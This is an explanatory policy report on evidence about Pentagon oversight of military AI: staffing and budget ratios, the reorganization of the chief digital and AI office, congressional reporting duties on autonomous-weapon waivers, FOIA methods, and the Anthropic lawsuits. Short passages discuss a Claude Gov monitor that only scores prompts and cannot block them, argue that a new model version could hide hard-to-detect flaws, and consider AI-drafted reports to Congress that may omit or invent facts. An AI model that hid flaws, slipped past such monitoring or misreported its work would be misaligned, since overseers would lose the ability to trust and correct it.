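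### Two ratios and what they hide

The number of programs per staff post can show whether capacity is keeping up with work. DOT&E had 265 programs on its fiscal 2024 oversight list and, in GAO's table, 89 civilian posts in May 2025, or 3.0 programs per post. By January 2026 it had 173 programs and 45 posts, or 3.8 programs per post, an increase of 29 percent. If the starting figure is 126 posts instead of 89, the initial ratio is 2.1 and the increase is 83 percent.

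Even the larger increase may understate the loss, because the ratio of programs to posts falls when a program is dropped as well as when someone is hired. If all 265 programs had stayed on the list, there would have been 5.9 per post. The average also gives a small drone the same weight as an aircraft carrier, and it doesn't show how unevenly staffing recovered. By January 2026, cyber assessment had regained nine of its ten posts, while land warfare had five of its former 19.

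Comparing oversight money with autonomy spending gives a more dramatic result. For fiscal 2027, the department requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its organization for autonomous weapons, and about $2 for DOT&E for every $1,000 of that. In fiscal 2026, when the group's budget line was only $225.9 million, the ratio was $1,488 per $1,000.

Most of that fall comes from which budget lines are counted. About $53.6 billion of the group's request is mandatory money, part of a Department of War (2026) request for $350 billion outside the ordinary appropriations bills. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Approve $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill Amid Reconciliation Uncertainty* reported doubt over whether Congress would provide the reconciliation money. Without the mandatory money, the fiscal 2027 ratio is $112 per $1,000. The fiscal 2026 ratio is also inflated, because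 it omits a separate line that held another $1 billion for unmanned systems that year. Including that line lowers the ratio to $272.

Even the pairing most favorable to the department shows a fall of more than half, from $272 to $112. The size of the fall depends almost entirely on what one counts. Neither version shows what share of autonomy spending goes to testing, because DOT&E's account covers every kind of weapon and the services pay for many tests from their own budgets.

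### How moving CDAO broke the record

Reorganizations can make a budget or staffing figure drop sharply while the work continues under another name. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the department's central AI office through three positions in the reporting structure. In 2018 it was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under the chief information officer. Its successor, CDAO, reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when Steve Feinberg, who holds that post, made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

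Staff counts aren't directly comparable across these stages. CDAO began supervising the Defense Digital Service, so a larger headcount than the old center's would not necessarily mean more people working on AI. The chief data officer was to work with CDAO while still reporting through the chief information officer, so analysts could reasonably disagree about which office to count that person in.

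The budget lines are even more misleading. The two research lines with CDAO in their names totaled $339 million in fiscal 2025, but the fiscal 2027 request for them is $11 million, 97 percent less. Over the same period, a line called "Alpha-1 Development Activities" grows from $49 million to $1.47 billion. Another, "Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities", first appears in fiscal 2026 with $387 million, just as the larger CDAO line falls by $316 million. The new line may have absorbed the old one, but the table doesn't include reasons for the changes. It would almost certainly be wrong to conclude from these figures that the department cut its AI office by 97 percent. An observer would need the justification books to find out who runs each line and what it funds.

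Feinberg argued that the move would tie AI research and engineering more closely to operational use and clarify who pays for shared AI platforms. This could make adoption sounder as well as faster, if the people who find a flaw work for the same official as those who can fix it. The under secretary also takes part in the first senior review of autonomous weapons, so the department's AI specialists now work for someone who must judge a weapon's design and test plan.

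The worry is that CDAO has lost its direct route to the deputy secretary. When CDAO thinks a system needs more testing, its head must now persuade an under secretary whose Barrier Removal Board exists to clear obstacles to fielding. If the under secretary disagrees, the deputy secretary may never hear of the dispute.

Published criticism of the move has mostly concerned CDAO's influence rather than its safeguards. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". The Congressional Research Service cites the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Senior officials reportedly thought that reporting to the same under secretary had impeded the unit's influence, and Congress later had it report directly to the secretary. Both examples suggest that CDAO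 may lose influence, but losing influence could slow AI adoption as easily as weaken safeguards. Evidence of weaker safeguards would be a Responsible AI objection that the under secretary overruled or never passed on.

### Other gaps in the figures

- Budget lines will probably move again. Hegseth ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July. Next year's autonomy money may therefore appear under a different name.

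- Civilian headcounts omit contractors and military staff, and may omit people on loan from the services. The figure of 30 posts in June 2025 doesn't capture the loss of the Institute for Defense Analyses' analysts, so it probably understates how much capacity DOT&E lost that month.

- Classified programs account for $58.7 billion of the research and testing request for fiscal 2027, or 17 percent, up from $37.2 billion the year before. Testing or autonomy money could be growing there unseen.

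- Some weaknesses predate 2025. If 20 of DOT&E's 126 posts were already vacant, the reorganization removed at most 76 working civilians and not 96. GAO found that 22 of 40 defense components had planned civilian cuts in at least one year from fiscal 2023 to 2025. The seven vacancies among the ten Responsible AI posts may also be old.

### Claims the data can support

The figures support the claim that DOT&E's capacity has eroded. The same table shows authorized civilian posts before and after a dated order, and GAO independently concluded that the changes had reduced the office's ability to oversee testing. The department also asked Congress to cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, though this is evidence only of a request, not of an enacted cut.

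The record shows that CDAO now sits lower in the hierarchy, but it doesn't yet show whether the office has more or less money and staff for checking AI. There also isn't enough evidence to claim that the military now tests its AI weapons less. That claim would require test counts for particular AI systems before and after May 2025, or test reports showing that someone had skipped a step.

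## What Congress is told and what reaches the public

Congress can demand test records that outsiders never see. Each of the last three annual defense authorization acts has required the department to report on its autonomous weapons or its AI. Those reports go to committees. The public can read the laws that require them and whatever lawmakers later say, ask or write into the next bill.

### What the department must report

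| Law | What the department must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act | A briefing on any change to Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1066 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | A written notice of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of the waiver |
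| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | Briefings on a framework for assessing AI models | Within 30 days of each major milestone |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1535 | A report on policy for advanced AI | By January 31, 2027 |

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a legal commentary on the defense acts, explains that the first three duties build on one another. The briefing on changes must describe each change and give the reasons for it. The annual report must include weapons that received a waiver of the senior review. Congress passed that requirement in December 2024, so at least one report should have reached the defense committees by now.

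The waiver notice is the newest of the three, and its full wording is public in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The secretary must notify the congressional defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers) of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". Each notice must contain:

- the rationale for the waiver
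- a description of the autonomous weapon system or technology it covers
- the waiver's anticipated duration.

The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex. Section 1061 also added legal reviews to three of the items required in the annual report, so anyone who checks a report against the original 2024 wording will be using an incomplete list.

The words "successor directive" mean the duty should survive the update that NSPM-11 ordered, as long as the new text is also a directive. Congress also asked for the anticipated duration of waivers, although Directive 3000.09 sets no expiry date for them. The department doesn't have to tell the committees if a waiver lasts longer than anticipated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update in that case, and regular updates on waivers with no end date, since waivers from earlier years might not appear in the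 annual reports.

Some ways around the senior review would produce no notice. If a program office classifies a drone swarm as semi-autonomous, the swarm needs no senior review, so there is no waiver to report. The Barrier Removal Board might also waive a testing rule under its own authority, and the department's lawyers could argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive. A complete set of notices would show how often the department used the directive's waiver clause, but not how many autonomous weapons avoided the senior review.

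### Why silence about waivers proves little

Basumallik and colleagues' July 2026 review mentions no waiver notice or annual report that had become public. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and which weapons it has reviewed. Outsiders therefore don't know how many waivers have been granted, or whether any have been granted.

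Although section 1061 uses the word "unclassified", it doesn't require anyone to publish what the secretary sends to the committees. If the department granted a waiver in March and notified the committees in April, it would have complied with the law, and the public might still know nothing in December. The public record could look the same if the department had granted no waiver, or had granted one and illegally failed to report it.

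The absence of news about a waiver is weak evidence that the department granted none, as some invented figures show. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the department granted a waiver this year, and a 20 percent chance that news of a waiver would get out. After a year without news, the observer should lower the first estimate only to about 26 percent. If the law required publication and the department complied 95 percent of the time, a year without news would lower it to about 2 percent.

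A published notice would be strong evidence that officials had bypassed the senior review for a particular weapon. The waiver clause leaves the testing duties in place, so a notice wouldn't show that the weapon had gone untested. The notice requirement dates only from December 2025, so showing that waivers had become more common than in earlier years would take the annual reports or some other count.

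Outsiders can ask a committee or one of its members how many notices it has received under section 130g of title 10, the part of the US Code where section 1061 placed the duty to notify. The number alone would not identify any weapon, so the committee would have less reason to withhold it. Hearings sometimes produce such answers. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) has posted the transcript of a May 2026 subcommittee hearing with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

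Congress amended the law to add legal reviews to the annual report only a year after first requiring it, so some lawmakers evidently wanted information that the original wording didn't guarantee. The amendment doesn't show that anyone had skipped a legal review.

### The framework for assessing AI models

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act covers AI models generally, not just weapons. It requires a CDAO-led team to develop a standard way to assess the models the department uses, including their performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. Congress passed the act a month before Hegseth's AI strategy, which left out the department's five Ethical Principles. If the act means those principles, the department is legally required to assess compliance with them even though the strategy omits them.

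Outsiders can fairly complain that something is missing only after its deadline. The department had to set up the team by June 1, 2026. It must finish the framework by June 1, 2027, and the assessments of its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The lack of a framework in December 2026 is therefore neither a breach of the law nor evidence of erosion. The committees were due a briefing on the team by early July 2026, so their members should know whether it exists.

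Basumallik and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the section. Congress set no minimum standard of performance, so the department could assess a model, find it poor and keep using it without breaking this law. The section also defines "major" systems as those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems used only for research or testing. A targeting tool used by 40 specialists would not qualify, even though its mistakes could matter far more than those of a chatbot with a million users. It is unclear how far the framework will apply to smaller systems.

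Section 1535 required the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. Three months later, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the department had done so. They did not find this alarming, because the department has no duty to announce the committee's creation. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days, so Congress may know more than the public does. The obvious next thing to ask about is the committee's report to Congress, due on January 31, 2027.

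### What the fiscal 2027 bill would add

The next defense authorization act could put much of Directive 3000.09 into law, but the House and Senate versions differ.

The House committee's text would give the department a year from enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

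The Senate committee's text is more detailed. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the existing review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. The text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

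O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps in protecting civilians remain.

Two of the Senate provisions would create evidence about practice, which is the hardest kind to get. One would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The other would set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If Congress passed both, an auditor investigating a strike could look up what the weapon had recorded instead of relying on officials' recollections. The public would benefit only if the department, an auditor or a committee released some of this evidence. The Senate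 text also makes DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions, despite the requested cut to its budget.

None of this appears to be law yet. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version. Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran, and House leaders planned to attach a contested voting bill. Congress's disputes with the Pentagon go beyond the war. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between the two.

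In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. That month, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking Congress to put guardrails in the act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of a spending bill, cites the authorization act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that the act was still a bill when the committee wrote the summary.

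If the negotiators drop the Senate provisions, Congress will not have removed any safeguards, because the provisions never took effect, though critics may say it did. If the provisions pass, observers should check what happened to the directive's waiver process. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text doesn't mention the process, so it's unclear whether it would survive.

### No public list of systems

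Even a full set of notices and reports would leave outsiders unable to say which systems the department's safeguards ought to cover.

A 2020 executive order required civilian agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses, excluding classified and sensitive ones, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required the agencies to publish them. White House guidance from April 2025 kept the requirement. GAO explained in a July 2025 report on generative AI that the Defense Department is exempt from certain statutory and public inventory requirements, so GAO left it out of that part of its review.

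GAO could count 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024 at the 11 civilian agencies it compared. It could also sort the generative AI uses by purpose and by stage of development, from first idea to retirement. For the Defense Department, the public has the total of 378 that officials gave GAO for its October 2026 audit, but no published list of what that total includes.

Without a complete list of military AI systems, an observer who finds test reports on 12 of them can't tell whether those are most of the systems that needed testing or a small fraction. They also can't draw a random sample or notice when a system disappears from one year to the next. An observer can build a partial list from budgets, contracts, hearings and audits, but it will overrepresent systems that someone wanted to publicize or that had already drawn an auditor's attention. Any finding based on it should be limited to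 the systems named in public.

A civilian agency that waives a required risk practice for a "high-impact" AI use, such as one that could affect people's privacy or access to benefits, must publish a summary of the waiver, as far as the law allows. By contrast, when the Pentagon waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, it has to tell only Congress's defense committees.

A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a complete list would help adversaries work out what the US military can and can't do, and even harmless entries might together reveal a pattern. The argument is stronger for withholding some entries than for withholding all of them, since the civilian rules already allow agencies to leave out sensitive uses. The department could list its uses in payroll, maintenance and medicine at little risk, though critics worry more about other systems.

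A public inventory wouldn't settle disputes about trends either. The totals for the Energy Department and NASA fell between 2023 and 2024, which their officials attributed to a clarified definition of research and development. The exemption predates the current administration, so the lack of a public inventory is a longstanding weakness rather than evidence of erosion since January 2025.

### Senator Gallego's letter

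Members of Congress can also request information directly. On June 12, 2026, a week after President Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (Gallego, 2026). He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26.

| Question | Measure | What a specific answer could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How will the updated directive prevent friendly fire, including from AI targeting recommendations? | Rule | Whether the update will cover advisory software |
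| 2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries would use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine US access to allied territory? | Practice | Whether an assessment exists, and its date |
| 3. How does the department balance speed against the risk that adversaries will manipulate these weapons? | Unclear | Very little, unless the answer names a test or a limit |
| 4. What safeguards protect civilians in host nations? | Rule, possibly practice | Which rules officials think apply |
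| 5. Do officials brief allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often? | Practice | Dates and frequency |
| 6. Who handles civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have dedicated staff for it? | Capacity | A headcount |

The sixth question is the most useful to an outsider, because an answer such as "none" or "four people" would give a baseline that someone could check against a year later. The third question is the easiest to answer without disclosing anything, because an official can say that the department takes both speed and security seriously.

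The letter shows that Senator Gallego was worried and warned the department. He wrote it before any new text was public, so it can't establish that the update would weaken anything. He also describes the current directive as ensuring that weapons work as intended, but that is its purpose, and he gives no evidence about how well the directive works.

An answer would establish the department's official position on a given date. It would be much more useful if it gave a number or named a document, because a later audit or hearing could then contradict it. A general assurance would add little to what officials already say in public.

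The letter and DefenseScoop's report on it don't show whether Hegseth replied, since the report describes the deadline as still ahead. Observers could ask Gallego's office. A failure to reply would be weak evidence about the weapons, because the senator chose the deadline himself and a letter from one senator doesn't legally oblige the department to answer. Missing a deadline in section 1061, by contrast, would break the law. Officials might also have answered in a classified briefing. On June 26 they were only three weeks into the rewrite, so they may not have had an answer to the first question.

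A long run of unanswered letters would be better evidence that the department was resisting oversight. To show that the resistance had worsened since January 2025, an observer would need to count how many similar letters the department answered before then.

### Reports drafted with AI

On the date of Gallego's letter, Michael, who was due to receive a copy, described using AI to draft reports to Congress. His example, in the transcript of Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), was loading the relevant papers into an AI tool and having it draft a required report in five hours instead of 200. He did not name the report.

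Another official, deputy assistant secretary Jacob Glassman, had told a similar story in April. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, he told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, for a report it owed Congress. The team came back about a week later and called the result its best report in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman didn't identify the report either, so nobody outside the department can compare it with earlier ones.

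Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026). AI could help staff deliver these reports on time, and staff who write them without AI also make mistakes.

It was unclear how the department verifies these reports, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article. When the moderator at the Hudson event raised the risk of hallucinations (false statements that an AI model produces as if they were fact), Michael said that "there's risks in everything". He mentioned hour-long training sessions, written policies and guardrails like those on a web browser, but described no procedure for checking a report before it goes to Congress. The department didn't respond to Rogelberg's request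 for comment. Some of the 195 hours saved may previously have been spent reading the files and catching figures that didn't match.

Neither official said that anyone had used AI to write a waiver notice or the annual report on autonomous weapons. If someone did, omissions would be a bigger worry than weapons the AI made up. A committee would probably ask about a weapon it had never heard of, but it might not notice that the draft had left out one of nine approved systems, particularly if it had no independent list to check against.

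AI drafting also makes it harder for outsiders to judge an office's capacity. Glassman said that the department had lost some very good people and that he was not willing to tell Congress it wouldn't get its report. In the past, a short-staffed office might have delivered late or not at all, and the missed deadline would have been a sign of the shortage. Now the report can arrive on time and read well, so punctuality is weaker evidence that the office has enough people to do the work the report describes.

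The reports still have value because the department is responsible for what it tells Congress, whoever drafts them, and readers can hold officials to figures that carry a date. It is sensible to trace important figures to a test record, a contract or an audit, and to ask whether a named official compared the final text with the underlying files.

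## Using information requests and court records

The department keeps copies of the waiver notices and annual reports it sends to the defense committees, and anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA requests have to go to the department because the act doesn't cover Congress or GAO. Even a failed request can be useful. For example, if officials replied that they were withholding two waiver notices, they would confirm that two exist.

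Lawsuits can also make records public, sometimes faster than information requests do. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sued the department for designating it a supply chain risk. The court files include sworn accounts of how the department tests and uses a commercial model.

### Making a request

1. Pick the office that would hold the record. The military services and many defense agencies have their own FOIA offices. A single office serves the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff, and it handles requests for the records of CDAO and DOT&E.

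2. Describe records instead of asking a question. The description must let an employee who knows the subject find the records with reasonable effort. Officials have no duty to do research or write new documents. "Is Maven safe?" is therefore not a valid request, and "all records about Maven" will probably bring a letter asking the requester to narrow it. A workable request names an office, a type of document, and a start and end date.

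3. Settle the fees. Commercial requesters pay for searching, review and copying. Journalists and universities pay only for copying beyond 100 pages, while most other people also pay for searches longer than two hours. Anyone may ask for a waiver by explaining how the records would add significantly to public understanding of what the government does. Stating a maximum payment saves a round of letters.

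4. Ask for faster handling only if there are grounds for it. The requester must certify that delay could endanger someone's life or safety or, if the requester's main work is informing the public, that the public urgently needs to know about some government activity. Officials must rule on this within 10 calendar days. An approaching vote on autonomous weapons might qualify, but a general interest in military AI would not.

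5. Count the days. Once the right office has the request, officials have 20 working days to decide whether to comply and which exemptions to claim. They can take 10 more in unusual circumstances, such as a need to consult another agency. A letter with a tracking number isn't a decision. The deadline also applies only to the decision, so the records themselves may arrive much later.

6. Appeal a refusal. The requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the department, which then has 20 working days to answer. An appeal can challenge the search as well as the redactions.

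7. Sue in federal district court if the appeal fails. A requester can skip the appeal if the department misses its first deadline. The department has to prove that each exemption applies, usually with a sworn declaration and an index of what it withheld. The index can be worth having even if the requester loses, because it lists documents and their dates.

### Exemptions and what a refusal reveals

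| Exemption | What it protects | Military AI records it could block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Error rates of a targeting tool, reviews of secret weapons |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | Staffing at some intelligence agencies, some technical data on weapons |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | A vendor's prices, model details and test results |
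| 5 | Internal advice before a decision, and lawyers' advice | Drafts of the new Directive 3000.09, legal reviews of weapons |

The third exemption affects Maven directly. A federal statute lets the department withhold the organization and headcount of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's imagery work. A request for a staffing table could therefore succeed at CDAO and fail at the agency, even if both tables were equally harmless.

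The fifth exemption covers what staff recommend to the officials who conduct a senior review, but generally not the final decision. Officials who withhold material under it must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would cause harm. Under any exemption, they must release the parts of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so it makes sense to ask specifically for the date, the title and the page recording the decision.

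Officials may also reply that they can neither confirm nor deny that records exist, which lawyers call a Glomar response. This is lawful only if the existence of the records is itself exempt from disclosure. Officials have to give the same answer whether or not they hold records, because giving it only when they do would reveal that the records exist. An observer should therefore infer nothing from it about whether there are any records.

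A Glomar response is harder to defend once the agency has acknowledged that the record exists. The inspector general's website lists the classified Maven evaluation, so that office could withhold every page but could hardly refuse to confirm that the report exists. The law requires an unclassified text for waiver notices, which weakens any claim that a notice's existence is classified, though the department could still try to make that claim.

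A "no records" reply is more informative if the search was adequate. If CDAO said it had no charter for the Responsible AI Working Council, that would support GAO's finding that none existed. A "no records" reply about waiver notices would be some of the best available evidence that the department had sent none by the date of the search.

### Earlier releases and the queue

Before filing a request, an observer can check what other people have already obtained. Agencies must post released records that they expect others to want, or that at least three people have requested. Many FOIA offices also keep logs of incoming requests, and the website MuckRock publishes requesters' letters along with the replies. For each release, an observer should note who asked, how long the answer took, and which exemption the office cited beside each blacked-out passage. Different offices sometimes black out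 different parts of the same document, so comparing copies may reveal more of the text.

A shortage of released records about Maven, senior reviews or AI contracts since January 2025 would be evidence of secrecy or delay. Outside observers could not tell from it whether officials had conducted careful reviews or skipped them, because files could be classified and requests unanswered in either case. Showing that secrecy had grown would also require a baseline, such as an office that released a type of record in 2023 and withheld the same type in 2026.

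The department's annual FOIA report gives each component's backlog, its processing times and how often its staff used each exemption. For AI policy records, the most relevant figures are those for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, especially its median time for "complex" requests. A department-wide average would mix complex requests with simple ones that staff can answer in days. The fiscal 2026 report is not due until early 2027, so the annual figures available in December 2026 end in September 2025.

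### Two sample requests

The first request is about capacity. It goes to the FOIA office for the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

> Please search the Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, including its Responsible AI Division, for these records, dated from January 1, 2024, to the day your search begins:
>
> (a) any signed charter of the Responsible AI Working Council;
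>
> (b) for each council meeting, one invitation, agenda or set of minutes showing its date;
>
> (c) the Responsible AI Division's staffing tables, showing authorized and filled posts, dated closest to October 1, 2024; January 20, 2025; and October 1, 2025;
>
> (d) the version of the tracking sheet for the 64 lines of effort in the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway dated closest to January 20, 2025.
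>
> You may remove the names of junior staff. Please identify any item for which you find no record.

The second is about practice and names Claude Gov, a system the department is known to have used. Anthropic made this version of Claude for national security customers.

> Please search the offices of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and the Chief Information Officer for the final report of each evaluation that the department completed before approving a Claude Gov model for operational use, from March 1, 2025, to February 27, 2026. If a report is exempt, please release its title and date, the name of the office that did the testing, the number of test scenarios and the approval decision. I am not asking for information about military operations.

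The capacity request is much more likely to succeed. The records are probably unclassified, they already exist if GAO's account is right, and a staffing table contains little of the advice that the fifth exemption protects. The main risk is a long wait. Items (c) and (d) would show how many people the division had before the change of administration and how much of the Pathway was finished by then, which are the two figures missing from GAO's audit.

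Officials will probably refuse most of the practice request. They could call the results classified, the company could object that releasing them would expose business secrets, and the department could withhold evaluators' comments as internal advice. Anthropic has sworn that such tests take place, but judges generally hold an agency only to its own official disclosures, so the agency could still refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist (a Glomar response). Even a title page and a date, though, would be direct evidence that somebody had written up a test before an approval, while revealing little about the test's quality.

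### Automated classification

The department is preparing to change how it decides what is classified. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an October memo in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that a small trial of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment, start within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which have historically been reserved for designated officials.

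The system could make more records public. In an August notice to industry, officials described the existing process as slow, full of errors and prone to over-classification, with a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. This is separate from the FOIA backlog, which is measured in requests. Feinberg's memo cites the slow release of information and the resulting public distrust as one reason for the change. If an accurate system marked fewer harmless records as secret, officials would have fewer grounds for using the first exemption.

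The software could also repeat a mistake much faster than a person would. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that misclassification could happen at a larger scale, and that adversaries might piece together a secret from many harmless releases. If the department set up the software to prevent the second problem, the software might withhold staffing tables and meeting dates that the department would release today. A requester who sued would then want to know whether a named official had reviewed the decision or had only accepted the software's answer. The department did not immediately tell reporters which AI models the trial would use.

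### What the Anthropic lawsuits brought out

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the military's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy then required similar language in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one in a district court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

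Records followed the lawsuit quickly. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received Hegseth's written determination on March 19, ten days after suing. By April 22 it had filed a four-volume, 422-page appendix, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Much of the docket is free on RECAP, an online archive of federal court filings. Someone who filed a FOIA request on March 9, the day Anthropic sued, might not have been due even a decision until early April.

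The best guide to the evidence is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026). She describes emails between Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael, a four-page memo in which Michael explained the risk, and declarations (written statements signed under penalty of perjury) from both sides.

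According to Anthropic's declarations, the department began using Claude Gov through other companies' platforms in March 2025. The D.C. Circuit dated the department's use of Claude generally to 2024, writing in an April order that it was "in connection with various military operations." The passage, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), does not name the operations. By the court's account, measuring growth in use from the launch of Claude Gov would miss this earlier use.

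The declarations are more useful on testing. Before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use, its staff and the cloud companies that host the model conduct security tests and independent evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers questions but doesn't run or supervise the evaluations. GAO's survey could cover this kind of practice only through officials' answers about their own projects.

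This account is secondhand, though, because Anthropic's witnesses were describing tests that other people carried out. Judge Lin gives no scores, failures or rejected models. The witnesses also had a reason to make the testing sound thorough. Michael had argued that Anthropic might hide flaws in a model, and good testing by the department would make that less dangerous. The department would normally want to look careful, but here it would have gained from showing that its tests could miss something. The fact that it didn't rebut the account is some reason to believe the witnesses. But its lawyers may have preferred to lose the point rather than describe in public how the military tests AI.

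Another safeguard, a monitor in Claude Gov, works after deployment. It gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. If the department or one of its contractors keeps the scores, an inspector general could examine them as a record of practice. The order doesn't identify who reads them, if anyone does.

### What limits the department accepted

For about a year, the department used Claude Gov under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. They also allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During that time, CDAO gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and a defense security agency cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. The department was therefore once willing to work with a vendor that imposed such limits.

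We don't know whether the department respected the restrictions. According to the declarations, they were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used the model. That the company has not reported a breach is therefore very weak evidence that none occurred. On the three measures, the files establish that a rule existed and that the vendor had almost no capacity to check compliance with it.

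The department's later position is less clear than its public statements imply. Hegseth wrote on social media that the military must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. On March 4, the day after he signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about draft contract language, "I think we are very close here." One side may have been about to concede, or they may have found wording that both could accept. The email is good evidence that talks continued, but it doesn't show which limits, if any, the department would have accepted.

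The department's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that such models are inherently opaque and that a new version could contain hard-to-detect flaws. If they are right, the models replacing Claude have the same weakness. Any official who later says testing has made military language models fully predictable will have to explain why the department argued otherwise in 2026.

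Judge Lin also notes that the department conceded it made procedural errors in the designation. The concession is unusually direct evidence that officials departed from a written procedure. But that procedure protects contractors from unfair exclusion, so the concession doesn't show that officials also skip tests or weapons reviews.

### How much an oath adds

A witness who lies in a court declaration risks prosecution, a stronger deterrent than the embarrassment a press officer risks by exaggerating, and opposing lawyers look for mistakes. Parties also correct their own filings. On May 12 the government sent the D.C. Circuit a letter to "update statements" in its brief and a declaration, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. Anthropic argued the next day that the department "now tacitly concedes" factual errors, according to MLex's *Anthropic files reply brief in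 challenge to US supply chain risk designation* (2026). This is Anthropic's interpretation, which readers can check against the letter.

Michael has given a sworn and an unsworn account of what appears to be the same disputed incident. On a podcast covered by Fortune (2026), he said that after the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, Anthropic asked the defense software company Palantir whether the military had used its AI. In a sworn declaration dated March 17, he referred to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The sworn account is less detailed and commits him to less. Neither account proves that Claude played a part in the raid, since a company can ask about a use that never happened.

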